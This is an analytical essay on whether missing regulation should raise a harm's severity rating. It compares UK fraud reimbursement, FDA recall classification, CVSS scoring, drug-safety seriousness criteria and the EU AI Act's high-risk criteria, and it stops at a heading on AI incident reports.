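# Should the absence of regulation count as part of a harm's severity?

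## The question and the terms it depends on

A severity rating is a judgement of how bad a harm is. Regulators, aid agencies and companies use these ratings, usually together with the harm's likelihood, to decide which problems to deal with first. Fields that rate harms disagree about what should count towards severity. Some count only what happens to the victims, while others also consider whether anyone can prevent, contain or repair the harm, so a missing law can raise the score.

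Suppose fraudsters use the same AI voice-cloning service in two countries of equal size. They copy a person's voice from a recording, call that person's relatives, claim there is an emergency and ask for a bank transfer. Each victim sends $10,000. Country A requires the service to take down fraudulent accounts quickly and requires banks to reimburse victims. Over a year, the fraudsters deceive 200 people there, who get back 90% of their money. Country B has neither rule. The fraudsters deceive 1,000 people there, who get nothing back, so the total loss after reimbursement is fifty times as large in B as in A.

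Whether the harm in B is more severe depends on when the rater measures the loss and on whether repayment counts. On the day of the call, a victim in B has lost the same amount as a victim in A. Once A's banks have paid, the victim in A is $1,000 poorer and the victim in B is $10,000 poorer. It is much easier to agree that the harm in B is more widespread and less well repaired. Someone could also hold that B's problem is more urgent to regulate, because a new rule would do the most good there, but deny that a $10,000 loss is worse in B than in A.

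Both countries have rough counterparts. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), counted £249.6 million returned to victims in the year to March 2026, and firms reimbursed 89% of the value of claims in the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover such fraud with or without AI. In the United States, federal rules protect customers whose money is stolen, but a customer who was tricked into approving a payment can get nothing back. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Banks Say You Authorized It* that AI has made that loophole much wider.

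### Eight terms

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. In the two-country example, each of the main terms refers to something definite.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to people, property, institutions or the environment | A victim's lost $10,000, and the distress or debt that follows |
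| Hazard | The thing or event that can cause harm, described apart from who is exposed and who responds | The voice-cloning service in fraudsters' hands, identical in A and B |
| Exposure | The people or assets that the hazard can reach | Residents whom the fraudsters can telephone and who can send a transfer |
| Vulnerability | How easily the hazard harms those exposed | How readily a resident takes a cloned voice for a relative's |
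| Response capacity | The ability of institutions to prevent, contain or repair a harm | Takedown and reimbursement in A, neither in B |
| Severity | How bad a harm is if it occurs | $10,000 per victim in both countries, or $1,000 against $10,000 after repayment |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is over a stated period and under stated conditions | A resident's chance of losing money this way within the year, five times as high in B |
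| Risk | A judgement that combines severity with likelihood and, in some fields, with exposure, vulnerability and response capacity | The overall comparison of A with B |

The standard-setting bodies agree on most of this but combine the terms differently. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Safety aspects* counts exposure and "the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm" as part of probability. Country A's takedown rule fits easily into that category. A refund fits less well because it arrives after the loss, and the guide, which is concerned with protective devices and emergency stops, contains little about compensation.

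In 2021, the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) published a risk lexicon whose wider definition of harm expressly includes economic loss. The lexicon defines severity by the effect on the subject in the scenario under consideration, and it includes the number of people who could suffer the harm in the hazard's "level". Under these definitions, B's 800 additional victims raise the level of the hazard but do not change the severity of each loss.

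Disaster specialists divide risk into more parts. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) defines disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and its list of underlying drivers of risk includes a lack of regulation. It also describes mitigation as lessening the "scale or severity" of a hazard's impacts. These statements are compatible because response capacity can lower severity without being part of what severity means. Similarly, a seat belt makes injuries milder, but a doctor can grade a fracture without asking whether the patient wore one. Few people would deny that law affects how much harm occurs. The disagreement is over whether the absence of law should count in the severity rating itself, in addition to any effect it has already had on the victims.

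In work on AI risk, whether missing regulation counts toward severity can depend on how it is labelled. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues adapt a model from climate research in which risk results from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. They count a lack of control bodies, procedures or policies as vulnerability, and existing legal protections as response. They also count ineffective regulation as "policy risk", a separate type of risk that adds to the risk from AI. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Novelli, use the same four factors and hold that response affects likelihood while vulnerability affects severity. Together, the two papers imply that a missing regulator makes a harm more severe, while a regulator that exists but works badly makes it more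 likely. Neither paper argues for this distinction, and it is hard to see a reason for it.

### Three kinds of regulatory gap

A regulatory gap is the lack of a binding rule, its enforcement, or redress for a given harm. These can occur separately, so a rater who writes only "unregulated" has not identified what is missing.

In Country B, no law obliges the voice-cloning service to act when somebody reports a fraud. But companies sometimes act even when no law requires them to. Before October 2024, Britain had a voluntary reimbursement code for payment firms. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, by the consumer organisation Which?, gives the overall reimbursement rate for victims as 65%, up from 54%. A rater who had looked only for a binding duty under the old code would have found none, and might have wrongly concluded that victims recovered nothing.

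Now suppose that B copies A's takedown rule but gives no agency the staff or powers to enforce it. B has closed the gap in its written law, but the service ignores the rule and the fraudsters still deceive 1,000 people. The UN terminology similarly states that building codes need "a systematic regime of enforcement" to be effective. OPSS notes that some regulators use the likelihood of compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of harm. Those regulators are at least considering what firms do, which they could not learn from the text of a rule.

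A lack of redress is a separate problem, because fraud can be a crime that the police actively pursue while the victim still has no way to recover the money. Novelli and colleagues describe a medical case in which an AI system misdiagnoses skin cancer and outdated liability law leaves it unclear who is responsible for the error. Redress can also be partial. Britain's reimbursement scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency, and Which? reports that firms reimburse 97% for claims within the scheme, compared with 65% overall.

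The EU's AI Act keeps several of these matters apart. When the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, it must take into account the criteria in *Article 7* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). One criterion is the intensity of the harm and its ability to affect many people. Another is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. A further criterion, on existing EU law, distinguishes effective measures of redress from effective measures to prevent or substantially minimise the risk. The word "effective" seems to rule out credit for a law that nobody enforces. The Act also excludes claims for damages from the redress criterion, so a bare right to sue would not count. All of these criteria bear on whether a use is high-risk, but the Act does not require the Commission to call any of them severity.

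### Four routes from a gap to more harm

A regulatory gap can lead to more events, more victims per event, worse or longer injury, and less repair. The example includes only some of these effects.

B's 800 additional victims come by the first route, the second, or both, but the totals do not show which. A thousand victims could mean a thousand unconnected calls, or a few large campaigns that went on for months because nobody closed the fraudsters' accounts. The distinction matters to a regulator because better identity checks at sign-up might reduce the number of campaigns, while closing accounts faster would shorten each one.

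The example deliberately leaves out worse or longer injury, since every victim loses the same sum. In practice, someone who isn't warned may pay a second and a third time, and someone who waits a year for a refund may fall behind on the rent, so delay is part of the harm. In the first nine months of the British scheme, firms resolved 84% of claims within five business days and 97% within 35 days, according to the PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*. If the same refunds had taken two years, victims would have ended up with a similar balance but a considerably worse experience.

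A single gap in regulation can worsen a harm by more than one route. British evidence suggests that a missing refund rule can lead to more scams as well as less repair, so a rater who files it under repair alone will miss part of its effect. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that reviewed Britain's mandatory reimbursement policy, estimated that it had cut losses by about £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000, as Which? reports. The likely reason is that a bank which must pay for a fraud has more cause to stop the transfer. The policy's own effect may be smaller than these figures, because the regulator had begun to publish data on firms' fraud performance in October 2023, a year before the refund duty took effect, and that publicity may also have pushed firms to prevent fraud.

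The four routes also affect a score differently. More events raise likelihood. More victims per event raise the scale of the harm, which some systems include in severity and others, like OPSS, record elsewhere. Worse injury raises severity on almost any definition. The effect of less repair is the most disputed, because it leaves the original loss unchanged and changes only how much of that loss remains later.

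### Past incidents and future scenarios

The absence of regulation plays a different part in rating a harm that has happened than in rating one that might happen. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reserves "harms" for negative impacts that have occurred and "risks" for possible future harms under certain conditions.

For a past incident, the law in force and, in principle, its effects are on record. An investigator in Country B can count the victims and check whether any bank repaid them, without guessing what a refund rule would have done. The investigator does have to choose a date for the rating, because a loss can look very different once refunds arrive than it did on the day of the fraud. Facts may also be missing. Vei and colleagues cite earlier work that found curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often gave the same incident different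 severity ratings, partly because their information was incomplete.

A future scenario has no such record, so its writer must supply the legal conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. On that scheme, the assumed law belongs in the scenario. For example, "voice-cloning fraud next year" is too vague to rate until the writer specifies a country where banks owe no refund and nobody enforces takedown. A second rater can then check the rating. Ferrigno and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for AI in general, in which assessors start with a broad use and work down to specific deployments.

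If the scenario doesn't specify the law, raters will make their own assumptions about it. An expert in London may picture a victim who gets most of the money back, while an expert in New York pictures one who gets none, so their scores could differ even if they agree about fraud. This matters for large expert surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, covers 24 AI risks and collects ratings of severity separately from ratings of how vulnerable different actors and sectors are. Separate questions help, but respondents may still assume different laws when they rate severity.

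The scenario also needs to specify whether existing safeguards count. Novelli and colleagues distinguish intrinsic risk from net risk, which takes existing controls into account, and ISO/IEC use "residual risk" for what remains after protective measures. The scenario needs dates too, because a law can exist before it applies. The AI Act's provisions for uses on its main high-risk list take effect on 2 December 2027, so a scenario that runs from 2027 to 2028 includes time before and after they apply.

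### The competing views

One view, common in product safety, is that severity describes only the harm and that law belongs elsewhere in the assessment. Another is that a label should depend on the action it triggers. In drug safety, for example, "seriousness" is a yes-or-no classification that determines reporting duties and is distinct from severity. A third view, reflected in disaster risk indices, is that weak capacity to respond is a separate part of risk. A fourth is that a harm is more severe where nobody can contain or repair it, so a missing law can raise severity itself. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, face the same choice when they decide how missing safeguards and missing law should affect their risk thresholds.

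## The view that severity describes the harm alone

On this view, a harm's severity depends only on what happens to the victim, not on what institutions do about it. If Country B adopts Country A's refund rule in July, a $10,000 fraud in June and a $10,000 fraud in August are equally severe. Supporters of the view would count any refund as better repair, and any fall in the number of frauds as lower likelihood.

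The best argument for the view is that it lets people test whether a law works. Suppose B's fraud agency adds two points to the severity of any harm that no law addresses. On the day the refund rule takes effect, every fraud's score drops two points, before any bank has paid anybody. The scores would fall just as far if the banks ignored the rule. A researcher testing whether the rule reduced harm needs a measure that changes only when the harm to victims changes.

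Comparisons between places have the same problem. An agency that pools injury reports from several countries wants a broken wrist to count equally in all of them. If the severity grade also reflects local law, a higher average in one country could mean worse injuries or weaker laws, and nobody could tell which.

A grade for the harm alone is also easier to check. A doctor can confirm a fracture from an X-ray, and an accountant can confirm a loss from a bank statement. Neither is well placed to confirm that "regulation is inadequate", because that requires knowledge of the law, its enforcement and the routes to redress, and even lawyers may disagree about it.

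Supporters of this view can still count lasting effects such as debt or disability. But how long an injury lasts often depends on treatment, so the response to a harm can affect its severity grade. This happens even in US product recalls, where the rules take some care to separate severity from response.

### Hazard and response in a US recall

When a company recalls a product regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as a food, drug or medical device, FDA scientists evaluate the health hazard and the agency gives the recall a class. The company usually drafts a recall strategy, which is the plan for getting the product back, and the FDA reviews it. The rules for both steps are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart C—Recalls (Including Product Corrections)* (1978).

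Suppose a bakery ships 20,000 packets of oat biscuits, and because of a supplier's mistake, every packet contains peanut flour that the label does not mention. Section 7.41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, requires the FDA's scientists to consider at least six factors. The list was still the same in January 2025.

| Factor in section 7.41 | Finding for the biscuits |
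|---|---|
| Whether disease or injury has already occurred | Two allergic reactions, one of which needed hospital treatment |
| Existing conditions that could contribute to the hazard | Peanut allergy, and asthma, which can make a reaction worse |
| Hazard to different groups, especially those at greatest risk | Greatest for allergic children, who may not read labels |
| Seriousness of the hazard | Life-threatening for a severely allergic person |
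| Likelihood that the hazard occurs | High if such a person eats a biscuit, close to nil for everyone else |
| Immediate or long-range consequences | A reaction within minutes or hours, and in the worst case death |

On the basis of these findings, the agency assigns one of three classes, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines as follows:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that use of the product, or exposure to it, will cause serious adverse health consequences or death.
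- Class II: use or exposure may cause temporary or medically reversible health consequences, or the probability of serious ones is remote.
- Class III: use or exposure is not likely to cause adverse health consequences.

The biscuits would probably go in Class I.

These classes combine severity with likelihood, so strictly they grade risk. But the likelihood is the chance of injury when somebody uses the product or comes into contact with it, which doesn't depend on how many packets are still in circulation. The number in circulation matters for the recall strategy, for which section 7.42 lists five factors. The table applies them to two versions of the biscuit recall. In one, most of the packets are still in a wholesaler's warehouse, and in the other, shops have sold nearly all of them under three different brand names.

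| Factor in section 7.42 | Mostly in the warehouse | Mostly in kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the hazard evaluation | Class I | Class I |
| Ease of identifying the product | Easy: one brand, with a lot number on the front | Hard: three brands, and many people have tipped the biscuits into a tin |
| How obvious the defect is to the user | Not obvious | Not obvious |
| How much remains unused in the marketplace | 18,000 packets in the warehouse, 2,000 sold | 1,000 packets in the warehouse, 19,000 sold |
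| Continued availability of essential products | No concern | No concern |

A recall strategy must specify how far down the distribution chain the recall goes, whether to warn the public, and how many of the businesses and people who received the product to contact to check that they acted. These checks range from Level A, which covers every recipient, to Level E, which covers none. In the warehouse version, the bakery could stop most of the biscuits with one telephone call and then trace the 2,000 packets through the shops that sold them. In the kitchen version, it would need a general warning in the news media with pictures of all three brands, and probably Level A checks.

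If one sold packet in 500 reaches a severely allergic person, the recall has to protect four such people in the warehouse version and 38 in the kitchen version. The class is the same in both, which is right for an allergic person deciding whether to eat a biscuit, but an official can learn very little from the class alone about how big a job the recall is.

Suppose a new law required shops to program their tills to refuse recalled lots. Fewer people would buy the biscuits, but an allergic person who ate one would be just as ill, so the class would not change.

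The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, in a 2021 chapter on recalls, contains more evidence that the agency intends this separation. Medical staff may assess whether a recall would cause a drug shortage, but the form states that their assessment "should not impact on the health hazard". The manual also tells staff to reuse an earlier hazard evaluation when an identical or similar product has basically the same defect. That would make little sense if the class depended on stock levels, which may differ between last year's peanut biscuits and this year's. The committee must re-evaluate a hazard when there is new data on injury or illness, or new medical or scientific findings, but the manual does not list a change in the law as a reason to do so.

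The hazard evaluation normally influences the recall strategy, as one of the five strategy factors. The FDA says that Class I recalls may generally extend to consumers, Class II recalls to retailers and Class III recalls to wholesalers. These are only defaults, since strategies are "not necessarily dependent on the recall classification", according to the manual.

The classes do depend on law in one way. A recall, by definition, involves a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the laws it administers. Suppose that two infusion pumps carry the same risk of injury, but only one breaks a rule. That pump can be recalled and given a class. The manufacturer of the other can issue a safety alert, which the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022) reserves for devices that may pose a risk of harm but are not in violation. The missing rule puts the second pump outside the three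 classes but doesn't change the severity of its hazard in the FDA's system. Anyone who ranked dangerous products by counting Class I recalls would therefore miss products that injure people without breaking a rule.

### Where treatment enters the grade

The definition of Class II includes "medically reversible" consequences, so it depends partly on what medicine can reverse. The worksheet that FDA committees fill in goes further, with separate grades, in descending order of severity, for permanent impairment, injuries that need medical or surgical intervention to prevent or reverse permanent damage, and injuries that are temporary or heal without intervention.

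Suppose contaminated eye drops cause an infection. Antibiotics cure it within a week, but without them the patient loses the sight of that eye. In a city with good clinics, the infection gets the middle grade. For a patient who cannot reach a doctor, it looks more like permanent impairment, although the germ and the eye drops are the same and only the response differs.

A defender of the view can reply that "medically reversible" refers to what medicine can do, whether or not a particular patient gets treated. Some of the FDA's wording supports this reading. Its guidance on mandatory recalls of medical devices does not count an injury as "serious" if standard medical techniques can treat and reverse it soon after it happens. On that reading, the infection has the same grade everywhere, and the grade changes only when medicine's ability to treat the infection changes.

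Other questions in the FDA's guidance are harder to explain this way. Under the guidance, the committee should consider what percentage of the people at greatest risk are already under close medical supervision, and whether in practice all users would come under supervision if they needed it. These questions are sensible, since a faulty heart implant is less dangerous if doctors are already monitoring every patient who has one, but the answers describe the health service's capacity to respond rather than the injury.

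Some facts are considered both inside and outside the hazard assessment. Section 7.42 lists how obvious a defect is to the user as a strategy factor, but the hazard worksheet also includes whether the user can easily identify the problem. The guidance to committees lists whether alternative therapies exist under the hazard's consequences. The shortage assessment, which must not affect the hazard assessment, also covers alternative treatments.

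The European Commission has used medical care to measure severity more explicitly. Its 2019 guidelines for the EU's rapid-alert system for dangerous consumer products sort injuries into four levels. Injuries at the lowest level need only basic first aid, normally without a doctor. Those at the second may require a visit to an emergency department but usually not a hospital stay. Those at the third normally require hospital treatment and impair the victim for more than six months or permanently. The highest level includes deaths and severe loss of limbs or function. The level depends mainly on the care an injury needs, not on the care the victim gets. A badly broken leg needs hospital treatment even where there is no hospital. But the lower levels also describe the victim's condition after treatment, so they assume that treatment takes place.

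These cases are a problem for the claim that severity can describe the harm with no reference to response. They are a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a missing law should not raise severity, because none of the FDA's questions is about whether a rule exists, is enforced or provides compensation. Law could still affect the answers indirectly. For example, a law requiring hospitals to treat patients who cannot pay would save the sight of some people with infected eyes.

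The obvious fix is to grade every injury assuming the same stated standard of care. The grades would then be comparable, but they would understate what happens to people who get no care. A rater could avoid this by giving the eye infection two grades, one with antibiotics and one without. Product injuries alone cannot settle the broader question of whether the difficulty of undoing a harm should be a separate criterion.

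### A software standard that dropped the factor

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is widely used to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The score once took account of whether a fix existed, but its owner, FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer-security response teams, later removed that factor.

CVSS version 3.1 had a Base score for the flaw itself and an optional Temporal score for conditions that change over time. To get the Temporal score, an analyst multiplied the Base score by three factors and rounded the result up to one decimal place. One of the factors, Remediation Level, had these values:

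| Fix available | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Unofficial workaround | 0.97 |
| Official but temporary fix | 0.96 |
| Complete official fix | 0.95 |

With the other two factors at 1, a flaw with a Base score of 9.0 stayed at 9.0 if no fix was available and dropped to 8.6 once the vendor issued a complete one. That moved it from "critical", which begins at 9.0, to "high". A complete fix lowered the score by about 5%, but the lack of a fix did not raise it above the Base score. Even in version 3.1, the factor did not affect the Base score itself, which is the number that software vendors and public databases typically publish.

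Version 4.0, released in November 2023, has no Remediation Level. The list of changes in FIRST's user guide, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), marks the metric as retired and gives only "usually O" as the reason, where O stands for an official fix. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a commentary from the software-security company Finite State, explains more fully that analysts almost always chose the same value, so the metric gave them little information.

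FIRST dropped a factor that hardly ever varied, without arguing that the availability of a fix has no place in severity, so its decision supports the view less than it first appears to. The same practical problem may still arise with law. If raters mark nearly every harm from a new technology as unregulated, a "no regulation" factor will raise nearly all the scores together and barely change their order.

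CVSS also still takes some account of response. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, lets an organisation adjust the score for its own defences. For instance, if a vulnerable machine is on an isolated network with no internet connection, the organisation can change the recorded route of attack from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers the score. The vendor leaves such defences out of the Base score because it cannot know what protections each customer has. Version 4.0 also added measures called Recovery and Vulnerability Response Effort, which give customers information about response but never alter the score. Regulatory requirements are outside the system, and each organisation is left to weigh them separately when it decides what to fix.

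CVSS assumes the worst case when an organisation enters nothing about its own circumstances. The FDA's "medically reversible" category assumes, by contrast, that ordinary medical care is available. Both systems are meant to describe a hazard apart from local conditions, but each has to assume some level of response. Someone rating voice-cloning fraud on this view would also have to assume either that there is no refund rule, as CVSS might suggest, or that ordinary consumer protection applies.

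FIRST uses labels to reduce the risk of confusion. A score based on the Base metrics alone is labelled CVSS-B. A score that also uses information about current attacks and the local environment is labelled CVSS-BTE, which the guide describes as much closer to risk. Readers can therefore tell from the label whether anyone has considered local defences.

### An AI scale based on magnitude

Vei and colleagues take this view in the AI Harmonics framework, at least in their definition of severity. They define it as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts" from an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences, without mentioning law, remedies or the capacity to respond.

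The framework does not measure the magnitude of each harm, however. In their main demonstration, Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, which recorded the type of harm and the group affected. They then ranked nine groups from 1 (least severe) to 9 (most severe). Artists and content creators ranked 1, workers 5, users 6, vulnerable groups 7, government 8 and the general public 9. The ranking is an illustration, and anyone who applies the framework can choose another.

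Each type of harm then gets a score between 0 and 1. The definition uses the area under a curve, but with nine groups it reduces to a simple formula:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51. Political and economic harms came first because annotators mostly linked them to the groups at the top of the ranking, not because anyone had compared the damage from a distorted election with the damage from a crash.

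The results hardly changed when Vei and colleagues made up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups. The rank correlations between the resulting orders of harm types were all at least 0.97. Larger changes matter far more, since the score for physical harms can range from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order of the nine groups.

If annotators recorded only the voice-cloning frauds in countries A and B and counted every victim as a member of the general public, both countries would score 0.94. A supporter of the view would welcome the fact that the refund rule doesn't affect the score. But the number of victims doesn't affect it either, because the formula uses each group's share of the incidents, not the total. The size of the loss also makes no difference. The score would still be 0.94 if each victim lost $100 instead of $10,000, but it would be 0.06 if the victims were artists who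 lost $10,000 each and annotators recorded them as artists.

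## The view that a label should follow the action it triggers

An official who learns that voice-cloning fraud scores 0.94 in both countries still has to decide whether to investigate it, warn the public or draft a law. Supporters of a second view start from that decision. Many risk labels exist to trigger a duty, such as a drug company's duty to tell the regulator about a side effect or a developer's duty to have a product checked before selling it. They argue that the criteria for such a label should be whatever justifies the duty. They also want the label called something other than "severity", so that nobody mistakes it for a measure of how bad the harm is.

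This view allows a missing law to count if it is relevant to the duty that the label triggers. If Country B's fraud agency keeps a list of frauds that need new legislation, it has to check whether legislation already exists. The same agency can record each victim's loss as $10,000 without considering the law. So someone can agree that severity describes only the harm and still hold that severity alone should not decide who must act.

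### "Severe" and "serious" in drug safety

Drug regulators have kept these two judgements apart for more than thirty years. In 1994, the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on common rules for medicines, endorsed a guideline called E2A. It deals mainly with side effects that companies discover while still testing a drug. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) is the American edition.

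In E2A, "severe" refers to the intensity of an event, which can be mild, moderate or severe. A headache can be severe and still have little medical importance. "Serious" depends on what happened to the patient or what action followed, and usually goes with events that threaten the patient's life or ability to function. Companies use seriousness, not severity, to work out what they must report. An event is serious if it meets at least one of these criteria, whatever the dose:

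- The patient dies.
- The event is life-threatening, which means that the patient was at risk of death at the time. It is not enough that a worse version of the event might have been fatal.
- The event requires a stay in hospital or prolongs one.
- It causes persistent or significant disability or incapacity.
- It is a congenital anomaly or birth defect.

Doctors can also use their judgement. An important medical event usually counts as serious if it may put the patient in danger, or if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. The guideline's examples include convulsions that do not lead to hospital admission, and intensive treatment at home for an allergic tightening of the airways.

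A serious reaction requires a fast report only if there is a reasonable suspicion that the drug caused it and it is unexpected, meaning that its nature or severity does not match the existing information about the drug. If such a reaction in a clinical trial is fatal or life-threatening, the company has 7 calendar days to notify regulators and another 8 to send as complete a report as possible. For other serious, unexpected reactions, it has 15 calendar days to report them.

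The table shows how these rules apply to four reactions in a trial of an unapproved drug. Doctors suspect that the drug caused each one. The brochure is the company's summary of what it already knows about the drug.

| Reaction | Intensity | Serious? | Fast report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, not in the brochure, treated at home | Severe | No | No |
| Rash, not in the brochure, patient admitted to hospital overnight | Mild | Yes | Within 15 days |
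| Fatal liver failure, not in the brochure | Severe | Yes | Within 7 days, with a fuller report within 8 more |
| Fatal liver failure, already in the brochure | Severe | Yes | Ordinarily not |

The patient with the headache may well have suffered more than the patient with the rash. But doctors usually admit people whose condition worries them, so an admission is a reasonable sign that a regulator should review the case. The company can also check an admission against hospital records, which is much harder to do with pain.

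The two deaths from liver failure are equally bad for the patients and their families. The rules treat them differently because fast reports exist to give regulators new information, and regulators already know that the second drug can cause liver failure. Severity can still make a reaction count as unexpected. If the brochure mentions hepatitis and a patient develops fulminant hepatitis, a much more severe form, that is new information for regulators.

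A company may also have to contact regulators quickly when no patient has been injured. E2A's examples include a major finding from an animal study, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer. Giving that finding a high severity score would be strange, since there is no victim yet, but there are obvious reasons to report it.

### When hospital practice decides the label

Admission to hospital is a response to an injury, and hospitals differ in how readily they admit people. Suppose 100 patients at each of two hospitals get the same mild rash from the same trial drug. One hospital admits all of its patients overnight as a precaution, while the other sends its patients home with a cream. If admission makes a reaction count as serious, the first hospital has 100 serious reactions and the second has none, although the patients were equally ill.

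E2A refers to an event that "requires" hospitalisation, which could mean that the patient needed to be admitted, whether or not they were. However, the guideline also describes its tests as "outcome or action criteria", which suggests that the patient must actually have been admitted.

The US National Cancer Institute's Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which cancer researchers use to grade side effects, take the other approach. Their five grades run from mild events to death, and the general description of grade 3 includes events for which hospitalisation is "indicated", meaning that the patient's condition calls for it. A patient who needs a hospital bed but lives too far away to get one therefore reaches grade 3, while a patient kept in hospital only as a precaution does not reach it on that ground. The severe headache could be grade 3 if the pain stopped the patient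 from washing or dressing without help, even though it is not serious under E2A.

Asking whether admission is indicated reduces the influence of local practice but doesn't remove it, because doctors learn at their own hospitals when to admit people. A doctor from the cautious hospital might sincerely believe that every one of those rashes needed a night on the ward.

This matters more for a severity grade than for a reporting rule. If the cautious hospital's admissions produce 100 unnecessary reports, reading them is a nuisance for the regulator but not a danger. Missing a patient who was in danger but never got to a hospital would be worse, and the room for medical judgement in E2A helps prevent that. The definition therefore works reasonably well for alerting the regulator, but it would work badly for comparing how much patients suffer in two countries. Supporters of this view want a separate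 measure for that.

E2A, like the FDA's questions about recalled products, accounts for response but not law. For example, a compensation scheme doesn't affect whether a regulator needs to hear about a new side effect.

### The criteria for adding to the high-risk list

Existing law is relevant to deciding whether to impose a new legal duty. The EU's AI Act labels certain uses of AI "high-risk", and developers of those systems then have to meet requirements on such things as training data, documentation and quality management. The European Commission can add a use to the list in the Act's Annex III if it falls within an area the annex already covers and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. Article 7(2), as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives eleven criteria for judging that risk, only some of which describe harm. Reversibility and existing EU law are both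 among the eleven.

| Criterion | What it describes |
|---|---|
| (a) The system's intended purpose and the context of use | Background to the other criteria |
| (b) How widely people use it or are likely to | Exposure |
| (c) The nature and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive personal data | Hazard |
| (d) How autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it | Hazard and response |
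| (e) Whether it has already caused harm or significant concern | Harm and likelihood |
| (f) How intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or one group in particular | Harm |
| (g) How far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot opt out | Vulnerability |
| (h) Imbalances of power, and the weak position of those affected | Vulnerability |
| (i) How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Response |
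| (j) The size and likelihood of the system's benefits | Neither harm nor response |
| (k) How far existing EU law provides effective redress, prevention or reduction of the risk | Response, through law |

Under criterion (i), the Commission may not treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, so it cannot discount a serious injury because hospitals are good at treating it. Criterion (k) covers only EU law, so a use that France regulates strictly under its own law could still involve a gap. This makes sense because the list imposes duties across the whole Union.

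The Act does not fully follow this view. All eleven criteria are formally for judging how great a risk is, so the Act treats a gap in EU law as evidence of more risk. That is defensible to a point, because people are at greater risk if nothing protects them. The benefits in criterion (j) are harder to explain as part of risk. If a system for sorting job applications saves employers time, the applicants it wrongly rejects are no better off. But the benefits are relevant to whether the Commission should put new duties on the system, since those duties might discourage people from using it. The list makes more sense as reasons for and against regulating than as a definition of risk, and a supporter of this view would say that the label should reflect that.

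The Commission can also take a use off the list if, on the same criteria, the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. A new consumer law could therefore help justify removing a use, even if the worst harm the system could do to a person had not changed.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the eleven criteria unchanged because it amends no articles between 6 and 10. It postponed the duties that follow from the label to December 2027 for the Annex III list and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

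The same regulation added a ban that follows the logic of this view quite closely. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to put on the EU market certain AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. In its stated reasons for the ban, the European Union describes the harm by its effects on victims, including lasting psychological damage, and does not suggest that an image hurts its victim more because the developer had no filter. The lack of a filter helps determine which developers the ban applies to.

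### Why a legal gap matters to a decision about new law

Suppose one AI system screens people who want to rent a flat, and another screens people who want an electricity contract. Suppose also that each wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, and that a wrong rejection is equally bad in both cases. Landlords have no duty to have a person check rejections, but the law already requires electricity companies to have a person check every one, so their 1,000 victims are the ones the checkers missed.

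The two harms are equally severe and equally common. But if a human check would catch 90% of wrong rejections, requiring landlords to carry one out would spare 900 people a year. The same law would not help the electricity customers, because it would repeat an existing duty. A legislator with time for only one bill should choose the one covering landlords.

Legislators can use the legal gap to judge how much a new rule could help, but it doesn't measure what it is like to be turned down for a flat. If the agency had added two points to the severity of the landlords' errors for lack of regulation, the ranking would have been the same, but readers of the scores would have concluded that tenants suffered more than electricity customers.

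A gap in the law also doesn't prove that a new law would work. The landlords' checkers might approve whatever the software recommended, and then the law would protect nobody. So a criterion such as "no existing law" is only part of the case for a new duty. The agency also needs evidence about what the duty would achieve, and the evidence from electricity companies would be a good place to start.

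### What triggers an AI incident report

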